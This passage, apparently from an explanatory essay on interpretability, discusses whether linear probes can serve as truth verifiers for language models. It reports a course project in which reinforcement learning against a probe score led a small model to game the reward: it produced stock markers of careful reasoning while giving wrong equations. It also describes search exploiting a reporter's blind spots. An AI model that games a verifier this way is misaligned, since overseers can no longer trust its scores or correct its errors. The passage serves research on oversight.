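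Researchers could test part of this by treating some domains as if they were uncheckable. They would choose a feature using only labels from mathematics and code, apply it to medicine or law, and compare it with expert answers that weren't used to choose it. Success would make it more plausible, though not certain, that the feature also works on truly uncheckable questions, since those may be uncheckable because they differ in kind. Mallen and colleagues suggest a smaller extension within programming. If a model learned from flawed examples to write insecure code in some contexts, a probe trained on code that people are sure about might still identify the flaws in harder code.

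Another obstacle is that probes often miss errors the model makes consistently. Researchers can use labels to measure how often this happens in domains where answers can be checked. In other domains, the model could give a false answer that the probe rates as correct and the user believes.

### When the probe's score becomes a training target

If a probe worked, developers would be tempted to train models to score highly on it, especially on tasks with no other way to measure success. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), an unreviewed Stanford course project, tested this kind of training on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The task was to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that equals a target, so a program could check every answer. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.98.

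When the students used the probe only to choose the highest-scoring of 16 attempts, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when they used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy as measured by the program fell from 57% to 32%. After a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every solution contained at least three stock features of careful reasoning, such as "step by step" or numbered steps. After ordinary training with the program as the reward, only 15% of solutions did. These features were correlated with right answers in the probe's training data, and the model learned to produce them with wrong equations.

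The students avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's score, so that a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. This fix requires a program that can check the answer, so it can't be used on tasks where no such program exists. The students tested only one task and one training method, and they did not repeat the reward experiment with their larger model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

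Search can put the same pressure on a probe without any training. In the diamond example, the system searches through many plans for one that gets a good report. If the reporter has a blind spot, the search will tend to find plans that exploit it. Choosing the best of 16 attempts is a mild form of this search, and it helped, but searching millions of plans would put far more pressure on the probe. Developers who want to use a probe to elicit the truth therefore have a reason to keep its score out of training and to check it against new labels as the model changes.
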